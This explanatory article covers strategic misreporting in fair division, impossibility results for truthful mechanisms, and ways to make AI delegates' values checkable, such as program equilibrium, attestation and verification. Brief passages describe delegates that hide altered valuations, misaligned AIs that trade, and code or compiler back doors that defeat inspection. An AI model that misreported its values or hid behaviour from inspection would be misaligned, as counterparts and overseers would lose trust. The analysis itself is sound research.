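# Could Verifiable Preferences and Transparent AI Delegates Stop Misreporting in Fair Division?

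## Why do parties misreport their values when a resource is divided?

Fair division is the study of how to split a resource among parties who want different parts of it. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach founded the theory in the 1940s, and people have since applied it to divorces, inheritances, border disputes and the sharing of computers. More speculatively, it also applies to dividing very large future resources among groups or AI systems with rival values.

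Theorists usually picture the resource as a cake that can be cut anywhere. Its parts differ, so one party may care about the icing and another about the fruit. Mathematically, the cake is the line from 0 to 1. Each party i has a density function fᵢ, which describes how much they value the cake at each point, and the area under fᵢ over a piece is the value of that piece to them. These values make up the party's valuation. Only the proportions matter, so let the whole cake be worth 100 points to each party.

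A division is proportional if each of n parties values its own share at 1/n of the total or more, which for two parties means at least 50 of 100 points. It is envy-free if no party prefers another's share to its own. When the whole cake is divided among the parties, every envy-free division is proportional, because each party values the n shares at 100 points in total and likes its own share at least as much as any other, so it must value that share at 100/n or more. With two parties, every proportional division of the whole cake is also envy-free.

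Both tests depend on valuations that only the parties know, and a party can often gain by misreporting, that is, by stating a valuation that differs from its true one. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes a company that divides scarce GPU servers among its teams. One team could use a slower alternative but claims to have none, and so gets priority over a team that really has none. The manager cannot check the claim, so the allocation may look fair on the stated needs even though the second team is worse off for being honest.

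Cut-and-choose, the best-known way to share a cake between two parties, has the same weakness. One party cuts the cake into two pieces that it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*, consider a cutter who values the whole cake evenly and knows that the chooser cares only about the leftmost quarter. If the cutter honestly cuts down the middle, it gets half. If it instead cuts off the leftmost quarter, the chooser takes that piece and the cutter keeps three quarters. The chooser can also manipulate the division by misleading the cutter beforehand about its tastes, as Mossel and Tamuz (2010) point out in *Truthful Fair Division*. Although an honest party can always secure half the cake by its own valuation, a party that knows the other's tastes has little reason to be honest.

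### Adjusted winner and a worked example

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the adjusted winner procedure for dividing several items between two parties. Its advocates have proposed it for divorce settlements and territorial disputes, and New York University patented it. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. Each party spreads 100 points over the items. In the first phase, each item goes to the party that put more points on it. Usually one party then has more points than the other, so in the second phase it hands over items, or fractions of items, until the two totals are equal. It starts with the item on which its own points exceed the other's by the smallest ratio, because giving up that item loses it the fewest points for each point the other party gains.

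If both parties report honestly, the result is envy-free. It is also equitable, meaning that both parties get the same number of points by their own valuations, and Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The procedure splits at most one item.

A and B are dividing a cake with two regions, L and R, each of uniform quality. A values L at 80 points and R at 20, while B values L at 60 and R at 40. In the first phase A gets L and B gets R, so A has 80 points and B has 40. A must then pass some of L to B to equalize their totals. If A keeps a fraction x of L, A has 80x points and B has 40 + 60(1 − x), which are equal when x = 5/7. A ends with 5/7 of L, B has all of R and the other 2/7 of L, and each has 57.1 points. Cutting each region in half would have given them 50 each, so they each gain 7.1 points because their tastes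 differ.

Let a and b be the points that A and B report for L. If a and b add up to at least 100, the same algebra shows that whoever reports the higher number gets 100/(a + b) of L, and the other party gets everything else. The higher bidder for L therefore wants a small sum, and the lower bidder wants a large one. Here are three pairs of reports.

| Reports for L | Who gets what | Points each, by the reports | A's true points | B's true points |
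|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80, B 60 (both honest) | A: 5/7 of L; B: the rest | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| A 61, B 60 (A misreports) | A: 82.6% of L; B: the rest | 50.4 | 66.1 | 50.4 |
| A 65, B 75 (both misreport) | B: 5/7 of L; A: the rest | 53.6 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

In the second row, A understates how much it values L, reporting just more than B does. A still wins L, but because L now appears to be worth less to A, A has to hand over less of it to equalize the totals. A's true score rises from 57.1 to 66.1, while B's drops to 50.4. This imbalance isn't visible in the reports, because by the reported values each side holds 50.4 points.

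B can likewise gain by overstating its interest in L. Against an honest A, a report of 75/25 would raise B's score from 57.1 to 61.3, because each slice of L that A gives up would seem to be worth more to B, and B's stake in R would seem to be worth less. Suppose both parties misreport at once. A lowers its report for L to 65, expecting B to report 60, and B raises its report to 75, expecting A to report 80. B now reports a higher value for L than A does, so the procedure awards 5/7 of L to B, who values it less than A does, and R to A, who hardly wants it. Each party gets 53.6 points by its reported values but only 42.9 by its true values, which is less than an equal split would give. Swapping shares would restore the honest outcome.

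Aziz and colleagues prove that at least one party can always gain by changing its report in cases like this one, where both prefer the same item but to different degrees and a fixed rule breaks ties. If the reports differ, the party with the higher number for L gains by moving closer to the other. If the reports are the same, at least one party gains by changing its own slightly. Some pairs of reports are almost stable, with one party reporting honestly and the other reporting nearly the same valuation. If A copies B this way, A gets just under 66.7 points and B gets about 50. If B copies A, B gets just under 62.5 and A gets about 50. So nearly all the extra value that adjusted winner is meant to share equally goes to whichever party better knows what the other wants.

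A party that reports honestly gets at least 50 points whatever the other side does, so any stable pair of reports that exists must give each party at least 50. Aziz and colleagues also show that if one party may choose how to break ties, exactly stable pairs exist and keep at least three quarters of the total value of the honest outcome. Their analysis assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, whereas the 42.9-point result comes from guessing those preferences wrong.

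How tempted a party is to misreport therefore depends on what it knows. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a misreport safe if it can never hurt the party that makes it, whatever the others report. Some rules allow safe misreports. If each part of the cake goes to whoever reports the highest value for it, and the reports have no common scale, a party can gain by doubling all its numbers. This is one reason for the 100-point limit. Under adjusted winner, B's misreport is not safe. If A honestly reports 80 for L, B gets 62.3 points by reporting 79 but only 37.3 by reporting 81.

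Hartman and colleagues then grade rules by how many other parties' reports a party must know before it can safely tell a profitable lie. They construct a cake-cutting rule that is proportional and Pareto optimal on the stated valuations. A liar needs to know all n − 1 other reports to exploit it safely, which is probably good protection in a large group of near-strangers. With only two parties, however, a liar needs to know just one other report, and two governments or two divorcing spouses may know each other's wishes quite well.

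### Truthful mechanisms and the revelation principle

The obvious remedy for misreporting is a truthful mechanism. A mechanism is any fixed rule that turns reports into a division, and it is truthful if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This standard is demanding because it must hold for every possible valuation and every combination of reports from the other parties, including foolish ones. When it does hold, a party can safely report honestly without knowing anything about its rivals.

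Procedures that avoid asking for valuations, such as bidding for regions or bargaining over several rounds, gain nothing by doing so. This follows from the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design. *DS 574 Algorithmic Mechanism Design Lecture #3* (Goldner, 2022) proves the version that matters most here. Suppose that in some procedure every party has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for it whatever the others do. In a new mechanism, each party reports its valuation, and the mechanism works out that party's dominant strategy in the old procedure and plays it on the party's behalf. The new mechanism produces the same outcomes as the old one. It is also truthful, because a false report could only make the mechanism play a different strategy for that party, and no other strategy does better.

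Goldner gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding their true value. If the auctioneer announces that every bid will be tripled, each bidder does best by bidding a third of their true value. The same person still wins at the same price, even though nobody has stated their true value.

A broader form of the principle covers procedures in which each party's strategy is best only given what the others are expected to do. Myerson (2007) proves this form in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* by imagining a trustworthy mediator who collects honest information and then simulates the lies that everyone would have told in the original procedure. Anyone with a reason to deceive the mediator would already have had a reason to change strategy in that procedure. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular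 information* (2007), the philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it later in the decade.

Myerson also gives an example in which a seller gains by lying. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 can expect a profit of $30 by telling the truth and $45 by claiming $80. Myerson can remove the incentive to lie, but only by letting one in six sales fall through when the seller's and buyer's values are $0 and $20, or $80 and $100. Truthful rules tend to lose some of the value of trade in this way.

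The revelation principle implies that if no truthful mechanism for fair division achieves some property, then no procedure that gives every party a dominant strategy can achieve it, however many rounds of talk or bidding the procedure has. The form of the misreport makes no difference. A party that picks an AI delegate with a more convenient valuation than its own has in effect filed a false report.

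### Tao's theorem

When everyone accepts the borders of the regions, it is easy to find a truthful and fair mechanism. It can ignore the reports and give A and B half of L and half of R each. Both get 50 points, the division is envy-free, and neither can gain by lying. However, each gets 7.1 points less than they would from adjusted winner with honest reports.

When parties divide a cake, their reports also determine where one stretch ends and the next begins. Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, observe that a mechanism must guard against lies about these borders as well as lies about how much a stretch is worth. Suppose a rule cuts every stretch of even value in half and always gives A the left part. A values the left half of the cake at 80 points and the right half at 20, evenly within each, while B values the whole cake evenly. If A is honest,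 there are two stretches, and A gets 40 + 10 = 50 points. If A claims to value the whole cake evenly, there is one stretch, and A gets the left half of the cake, worth 80 points. Hartman and colleagues point out that this kind of lie is safe.

Mossel and Tamuz give a short argument that no truthful mechanism that is deterministic, leaving nothing to chance, can give two parties exactly half each when their reports match and more than half each whenever they differ. Adjusted winner does this when the reports are honest. Suppose a deterministic truthful mechanism did too, and both parties report B's valuation. A gets some piece C, worth 50 points by that valuation. Now suppose A's true valuation puts all 100 of its points in C. A could get C, and so all 100 points, by copying B's report, so a truthful mechanism must also give A all of C when A reports honestly. B then gets exactly 50 points,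 although the two valuations differ and B should get more than 50.

So a truthful mechanism cannot guarantee both parties a gain whenever their tastes differ. For about a decade, it was unknown whether one could be proportional, meaning that it guarantees each party at least 50 points. Tao's theorem, set out in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021), shows that no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional. This holds even when there are only two parties, their valuations are piecewise constant (the density function is flat on each of finitely many stretches) and positive everywhere on the cake, and the mechanism may throw some of the cake away.

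The proof assumes that a mechanism is truthful and proportional, and applies it to six pairs of valuations. When both parties value the cake evenly, each must get half of its length. The next four pairs each change one party's valuation from an earlier pair. Because the mechanism is truthful, that party must do at least as well by reporting honestly as by reporting its valuation from the other pair, which determines more of how the mechanism divides the cake. These steps identify four equal parts of the cake, Q1 to Q4.

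In the sixth pair, the first party wants almost only Q1. The second values Q1, Q3 and Q4 about equally and barely values Q2, so proportionality entitles it to the equivalent of one and a half quarters. It can get little more than one quarter's length from Q3 and Q4 together, since otherwise the second party in an earlier case would lie to get the same. It therefore needs about half of Q1. But a truthful mechanism must give the first party nearly all of Q1, because that party could get all of it by claiming to value the cake evenly, so no division meets both requirements.

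Bu and colleagues also show that no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee each party even 97.4 per cent of a proportional share, which is about 48.7 points when there are two parties. They leave open whether a much lower guarantee is possible. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all valuations and whatever the other side reports, so a mechanism may still produce a fair result in a particular case, and well-informed parties may still reach one by lying skilfully.

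The theorem does not apply to some restricted kinds of valuation. Bu and colleagues give a truthful and envy-free mechanism for parties whose values all rise towards the same end of the cake, and Bei and colleagues give one for two parties who each place a uniform value on certain stretches of the cake and no value on the rest. The theorem also does not apply to randomised mechanisms. A mechanism can cut the cake into n pieces that are equal under every reported valuation and assign them at random. Mossel and Tamuz show that no lie then raises a party's expected share, which is always exactly 1/n.

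All these results assume that whoever divides the cake, like the manager with the GPU servers, knows only what the parties say about their valuations. If someone could check those valuations, would anyone still need truthful mechanisms?

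## How could a party's values be put in a form that others can check?

A party can send a delegate, an AI system or program that takes part in the division on its behalf. The other side can then examine the delegate, because it can't inspect the party's preferences directly. The party whose values should count in the division is called the delegate's principal. An AI system might also bargain for itself, and then the other side would have to examine that AI directly.

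Suppose that A, who values region L of the cake at 80 points and region R at 20, sends a delegate to divide the cake with B. B might want to know four things:

- What is the delegate's utility function? A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so here it is simply a valuation. A's code might appear to use 80 and 20 while an obscure line further down changes them to 61 and 39.
- Does the delegate act on that function? A program can store one set of numbers and bargain with another.
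- Does the function match the principal's values? The delegate might openly hold 61 and 39 and pursue them consistently, while A still values L at 80.
- Will the principal honour the result? The delegate might settle for 5/7 of L, and A might then seize the rest.

A delegate can do well on most of these questions and still pass on a misreport. If it openly holds values of 61 and 39, acts on them and has a principal who keeps its word, B still gets 50.4 points under adjusted winner instead of 57.1.

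### Publishing a utility function

The simplest proposal is for each party to publish its utility function. For A that means two numbers, and for a party with more complicated tastes it means a density function over the whole cake. Anyone could then calculate what each possible share is worth to each party.

However, a published function that nobody has checked is just another report. A can publish 61 and 39 as easily as it can tell them to a mediator, and has the same reason to do so. But publication lets people compare the numbers with A's behaviour elsewhere. If A later gives up half of R to get another fifth of L, the published numbers can't be right, because by those numbers A would be losing 19.5 points to gain 12.2.

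AI companies publish descriptions of their models' values in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave, but what a trained model actually pursues may be different. The Spec also doesn't assign numbers to outcomes, so B couldn't use it to calculate what a slice of L is worth to an OpenAI model.

A party could instead build its delegate from ordinary code, with a utility function that others can read. A commenter on *Constructability*, a LessWrong post about building advanced AI systems this way, warns that reviewers can still miss problems in the code. The commenter cites the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent but misbehave. The 2015 contest asked for a nuclear warhead inspection routine that would secretly let the host country pass off a fake.

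### Program equilibrium

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described how two parties could make their behaviour depend on each other's code, an idea that most later proposals for inspectable delegates build on. Each party writes a program to act for it, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different one.

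The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once will betray each other, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, character for character, and betrays otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. A player who submits any other program is betrayed and ends up worse off.

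The same trick works when A and B divide their cake by adjusted winner. They could both submit a program with these instructions: if the other program is identical, report 80 for L when acting for A and 60 when acting for B; otherwise, report the other party's true valuation as your own. Each party then gets 57.1 points. Neither gains by switching programs, because a party can't get more than 50 points, whatever it reports, when the other side copies its true valuation.

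Inspectable programs can enforce a bargain, but they don't determine which bargain A and B strike. In general, programs that read each other can sustain any outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure on its own, which here is 50 points. For example, a shared program that reports 61 for A and 60 for B would also be stable, and would give A 66.1 points and B 50.4.

Transparent delegates could even make it harder to reach a deal. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers AIs that commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions, and warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. If A's delegate can't accept less than 64 points and B's can't accept less than 61, no division of this cake satisfies both.

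These programs have a more basic problem in fair division: they can check each other's behaviour, but not whether the valuations written into them, 80 and 60, are true. B can read A's program and see that it will report 80, but not whether A really values L at 80. If B doesn't already know A's tastes, A can propose the program with 61 in it and call it honest.

Relying on identical text is also fragile, because a single extra space ruins the deal. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview with a researcher in the field, covers two approaches that are more flexible, one based on proofs and the other on simulations.

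In the proof-based approach, each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate if they search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove S, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

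In the simulation-based approach, each program runs a copy of the other and does what the copy does. To keep the simulations from nesting forever, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and simulates the other program otherwise. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, after a chain of about 20 runs on average. Against a program that always betrays, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time.

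### Negotiators that meet in an arena

The programmer George Hotz doubts that real AI systems could do any of this. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), written under the name geohot, he accepts that researchers have made the proofs work for a narrow class of programs, but expects advanced AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" that can't prove such things about each other. He adds that source code is the last thing a negotiator should give the other side.

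Hotz is right about programs in general, since no procedure can work out what every possible program will do from its text. But the parties can choose which programs to send, and a commenter on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* suggests that each party submit a legible program, or even a set of formal company bylaws, to negotiate on its behalf. These negotiators only have to reason about each other, so the parties themselves can stay inscrutable. Humans could take part on the same terms as AIs.

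The principals needn't see each other's programs either. They could agree on a closed computing environment, or arena, and each submit a negotiator to it. Inside the arena, the negotiators read each other's code, work out how the other will respond to various offers, and settle on a division. The arena outputs only this division, which the principals then carry out. Each principal has some reason to send a negotiator that is easy to understand and faithful to its goals, because an opaque negotiator may fail to win the other's cooperation and an unfaithful one may give up what its principal wants.

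A similar idea, the "negotiation box", appears in *Agenda*, which proposes infrastructure that would let people trade with partially misaligned AIs (systems whose goals differ somewhat from what their developers intended). To bargain credibly, the AI might have to admit that it is misaligned or outline its plans, and the developers might have to reveal their security measures. If they talked directly and then failed to agree, either side could exploit what it had learned.

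An arena lets the negotiators establish each other's utility functions and confirm that each negotiator acts on its own function. The arena doesn't show that a function matches the principal's values, and a party could send a negotiator that has no information about the party's real goals. The commenter who suggests legible programs concedes that the parties need to know something about the principals or their incentives before they can expect anyone to respect the verdict.

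### Building a successor together

Another approach replaces the principals. Wei Dai observed in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Merging saves them from bargaining with each other and enforcing contracts, but increases agency costs, the losses that occur when the people who run an organisation don't act in its owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this drawback. Two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new AI only while building it, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

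Dai credits Tim Freeman, another contributor to the list, with a method for this check. Suppose an AI called A wants to prove to another AI, B, that it runs certain code. A and B watch the construction of a new machine and both confirm that it runs the code. A then transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down, so B knows what code its counterpart now runs. If B does the same, the two AIs have merged. Dai later called the underlying technique secure joint construction.

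One side might hand over its resources while the other doesn't. To guard against this, Dai proposes programming the new machine to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer, and exactly as B would if A fails to transfer. The machine carries out the bargain only if both sides transfer. Neither side then loses by going first, assuming it can trust the construction process. Two rivals would still have to agree on a factory, and each would have to be confident that the other hadn't hidden anything in the parts.

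If all this worked, the parties would know the successor's utility function and could be confident that the successor acted on it. Neither original party would have any resources left to break the deal. But the parties would still have to state their values when they design the successor. If A claims 61 and 39, the successor will divide the cake on that basis, just as a mediator would.

Having the successor maximize a weighted average of the two valuations also causes trouble. If A's valuation has a weight between 3/7 and 2/3, the successor gives A all of L and B all of R, which gives them 80 and 40 points respectively. If the weight is below 3/7, it gives B the whole cake. At exactly 3/7, every division of L scores the same, so the successor has no reason to choose the split that gives each party 57.1 points. A and B could solve this by drawing lots before they build the successor, with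 a 5/7 chance of a weight just above 3/7 and a 2/7 chance of a weight just below it. Each would then expect 57.1 points, although A might end up with nothing. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, points out that two AIs that each follow standard decision theory may only be able to agree to merge into an AI that violates it.

### Reading an AI party's own goals

If one of the parties is an AI system, the other side could in principle read that system's own goals instead of a delegate's. This would remove the risk that the delegate's goals differ from its principal's. Human principals can't offer this, and most current AI systems can't easily offer it either, because they are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights, and no line of their code specifies what they value.

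In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, Jonathan Paulson considers it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions. If they don't, proposing that they merge their utility functions is not much better than proposing that humans merge theirs. Paulson compares AIs that read each other's source code to people who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) would have to be much better than it is today for AIs to feasibly coordinate this way.

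This is a reason to prefer simple delegates, even for AI parties that could reveal everything about themselves. An AI might be unable to show anyone its own utility function but able to write a short program that has one. However, using a delegate again raises the question of whether it matches its principal.

### Proving what a delegate's code does

When A's delegate is ordinary code, B can go beyond reading it carefully and ask for formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a program has some property for every possible input. For example, A could supply a proof that its delegate accepts an offer exactly when 80 times its share of L plus 20 times its share of R reaches a stated minimum. B could then rule out an obscure line that changes the 80 to 61.

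*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* discusses proof-carrying code for AI agents that acquire new skills from third parties. The supplier does the hard work of finding a proof, and the recipient only has to run a checker. A cryptographic signature is a weaker safeguard. It helps show who supplied the code, but a dishonest supplier can still sign a misleading program.

Proofs of this sort can take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Adam Chlipala of MIT told a meeting in May 2026 that proofs could do a great deal to rid programs and chips of security flaws if they took less work to produce. A delegate that divides two regions by adjusted winner could be far simpler than the core of an operating system, so the work of proving things about it is probably not a serious obstacle.

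Proofs about the code that runs a neural network don't show what the network values, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers and can run many different sets of weights. A proof that the code never crashes, or that it does the arithmetic correctly, applies equally to a network that values L highly and to one that values R highly. To prove something about a network's values, someone would first have to define mathematically what it means for billions of weights to value L at 80 points, and no agreed definition exists. It may be possible to prove that a small network never reports less than 70 for L, but that proof would cover only its reports, and the network could report 80 while pursuing something else.

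A proof also covers only the program or model that it describes. *btc-verified* (2026), a project to formalise Bitcoin's rules, can prove properties of its own model. According to its description, it can't guarantee anything about Bitcoin Core, the software that people actually use. For that, someone would also have to specify how Bitcoin Core behaves and prove that this behaviour is equivalent to the model. B has the same problem if A supplies a flawless proof about one delegate and then bargains through another.

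### Binding the delegate to its principal

Binding is assurance that the inspected delegate is the one that acts, and that its principal will honour the result. Programmers call one part of this the "trusting trust" problem, after a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson. He showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that doesn't appear in the source code. Another commenter on the *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* considers this the crux of the dispute. The commenter is surprised that people trust research on cooperating programs so much when they have no practical way to tell whether the code they received is the code that is running. The commenter suspects that no such way exists.

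AI companies already face a version of this problem. Before releasing a model, a company may publish a safety case (an argument that the model is safe enough) and invite outside auditors to test its claims. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* points out that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the company released the same system the auditors inspected.

Remote attestation is the most developed remedy. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that even the chip's owner can't read. When A loads its delegate, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. B sends the chip a fresh random number so that A can't replay an old answer. The chip uses its key to sign the number and the hash together. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hash against that of the delegate B inspected. If both checks pass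 and the chip is secure, B knows that A has loaded the right delegate.

Confidential computing combines attestation with a sealed, encrypted environment in which the program runs. The machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to see inside or interfere. Two parties could negotiate inside such an environment. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic of how organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each one's private data without revealing that data to one another. Harack thinks people could use the approach at scale today, since the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, increasingly have the necessary features.

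But B has to trust the company that designed the chip, the company that made it and whoever manages the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that confidential computing typically gives little protection against sophisticated physical attacks and isn't yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A delegate made of a few hundred lines of code would avoid the size limit. But if it ran on A's own machine, A could physically attack the chip to try to extract its key and sign whatever it liked.

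How much this matters depends on who A is. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial AI work, but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For such cases, Harack proposes a data centre that both sides oversee. A would run its computations privately on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints that identify the data without revealing it. Later, A would bring the data to the shared centre, where the commitments would show whether it was the original data. Agreed programs would then check whether A had followed the rules.

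If the delegate is a large neural network, B also needs to know which weights produced its messages. Provable inference would tie each output to a specific set of weights. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* account, current methods appear able to prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of provable inference. As of May 2026, many of the methods workshop participants discussed weren't ready for use at scale.

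A zero-knowledge proof would let B check A's computation without trusting A's chips. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation gave a certain result, and B can check it without learning the model's weights. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Researchers have been narrowing the gap since about 2024, and real-time proofs for the largest models look increasingly plausible within some years.

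A simpler method is to run the model again on the same input and check whether the output matches. Someone both sides trust would need the model's weights and a complete log of its inputs and outputs. The model would also have to behave identically each time, which isn't guaranteed, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result slightly. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes this problem. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a forum post about a proposed verification system, argues that standard software already normally gives identical results under fixed conditions.

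The working paper behind that post, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes equipment that operators could add to existing AI hardware. The equipment would disclose only information the parties had agreed on in advance, and no confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. Workshop participants also discussed sensors that record a data centre's power consumption. These give only a rough idea of what the chips are doing, but they don't depend on data from hardware that an adversary controls.

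Commenters on the proposal point out that a scheme like this covers only enrolled hardware. It can show that A's delegate ran on a particular chip, but not that A ran nothing else elsewhere. This hardly matters during the negotiation, because the arena can ignore every message that doesn't come from the attested delegate. The serious problem comes afterwards, when A could use other machines, or an army, to take more than the verdict allowed.

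Checking a delegate's code and hardware therefore can't show that its principal will honour the result, unless the delegate or a third party controls the resource. When a company divides GPU servers among its teams, the manager can assign the servers as the delegates agreed. Divorcing spouses can put their savings in escrow and rely on a court to deal with the house. Two governments may have no court that can overrule them both, and they can't put resources in escrow before anyone has reached them. A jointly built successor would avoid the problem only if the parties gave it everything, including whatever they could later use to take the resources back.

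## What would perfect knowledge of everyone's values achieve?

Suppose a referee knows for certain that A values L at 80 points and R at 20, and that B values them at 60 and 40. The referee can divide the cake without asking A or B anything, so neither can misreport. Tao's theorem therefore doesn't apply, because its proof compares honest reports with false ones. The referee can choose a rule solely for its fairness and efficiency.

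### Rules that become usable

One candidate, adjusted winner, gives each party 57.1 points when it uses the true valuations. Aziz and colleagues show that it always maximizes the lower of the two parties' scores. Leximin extends this idea to any number of parties by raising the lowest score as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

Another candidate is maximum Nash welfare, which picks the division with the largest product of the parties' values:

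u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Here uᵢ is the value party i places on its own share. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed maximising a product of this kind in 1950 to solve bargaining problems. In the example, if A gets a fraction x of L and B gets everything else, the product is 80x × (100 − 60x). It is largest when x = 5/6, which gives A 66.7 points and B 50.

Nash welfare is a compromise between maximising the parties' total value and maximising the smallest value any party gets. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) describes a family of rules that includes all three. Each rule raises every party's value to a power p, averages the results, raises that average to the power 1/p, and picks the division that makes the final number largest. This maximises the total when p is 1, gives the Nash division as p approaches 0, and maximises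 the smallest value as p goes to minus infinity.

| Rule | A's share | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | All of L | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 5/6 of L | 66.7 | 50 | 116.7 |
| Adjusted winner, leximin | 5/7 of L | 57.1 | 57.1 | 114.3 |
| Half of each region | 1/2 of L and 1/2 of R | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The Nash division gives B no more than it would get from half of each region, so A takes the whole gain from their different tastes. The same division results from a market in which each party has 100 tokens, L costs 120 and R costs 80. A gets more value per token from L, so it spends all its tokens on 5/6 of L. B buys the rest, which is R and the last sixth of L. The prices match B's tastes exactly, so B gets half a point per token from either region and gains nothing from trading.

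*(Almost Full) EFX Exists for Four Agents (and Beyond)* (2021) credits this kind of market, with equal budgets for everyone, to the economist Hal Varian. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) prove in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* that a strong version of this market always produces the Nash division of a cake. This explains why the Nash division is envy-free, because each party could have bought the other's share but chose its own.

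A direct argument also shows that nobody envies anyone else in the division with the largest product. Suppose A envied B, and the referee moved a tiny part of B's share to A, say a slice worth a thousandth of that share to each of them. B's value would fall by a thousandth, while A's would rise by more than a thousandth, because A values B's share more than its own. If the slice is small enough, the product goes up, so the original division can't have had the largest product.

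The argument only works if the referee can cut off small slices. Two heirs who both want a single house can't both be free of envy unless they share it or one compensates the other. With indivisible goods, maximum Nash welfare still guarantees that a party's envy disappears if one good is removed from the envied share, provided that some division gives everyone something of value. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that no other rule that maximises some function of the parties' values, unless it is equivalent to maximum Nash welfare, can guarantee that envy disappears after removing any fixed number of goods, even when all the goods are identical.

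The argument also assumes that values add up across slices. When a party values each extra slice less than the last, the Nash division can leave some envy, according to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), but the equal-budget market still leaves none. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* (2019) shows that the Nash division can be hard to compute, even with perfect information, if every party must receive a single connected piece, as neighbouring countries might insist.

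### What truthfulness costs

How much do the parties lose if the referee doesn't know their valuations and has to use a truthful mechanism instead? Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, take the Nash division as their benchmark and look for mechanisms that guarantee every party some fraction of its benchmark value. Their setting has a fixed list of divisible items and no money. They propose the partial allocation mechanism, which has three steps:

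1. Work out the Nash division from the parties' reports.
2. For each party, work out the Nash division that the others would have if that party were absent.
3. Give each party a fraction f of everything in its Nash share and discard the rest. To find f, divide the product of the other parties' values when this party is present by the same product when it is absent.

A's presence reduces B's points from 100 to 50, so A keeps half of its share and ends up with 33.3 points. B's presence reduces A's points from 100 to 66.7, so B keeps two thirds of its share and also ends up with 33.3.

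The discarded part penalises each party for lowering the other's score. Suppose B claims to value L at 75 and R at 25. In the ordinary Nash division, this lie would raise B's true score from 50 to 60. But it would also cut A's score to 53.3, so under partial allocation B would keep only 53.3 per cent of its larger share, leaving it with 32 points. Each party's final score here is the true value of its Nash share multiplied by the other party's reported value for its own share, divided by 100. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise that product, so no lie can do better.

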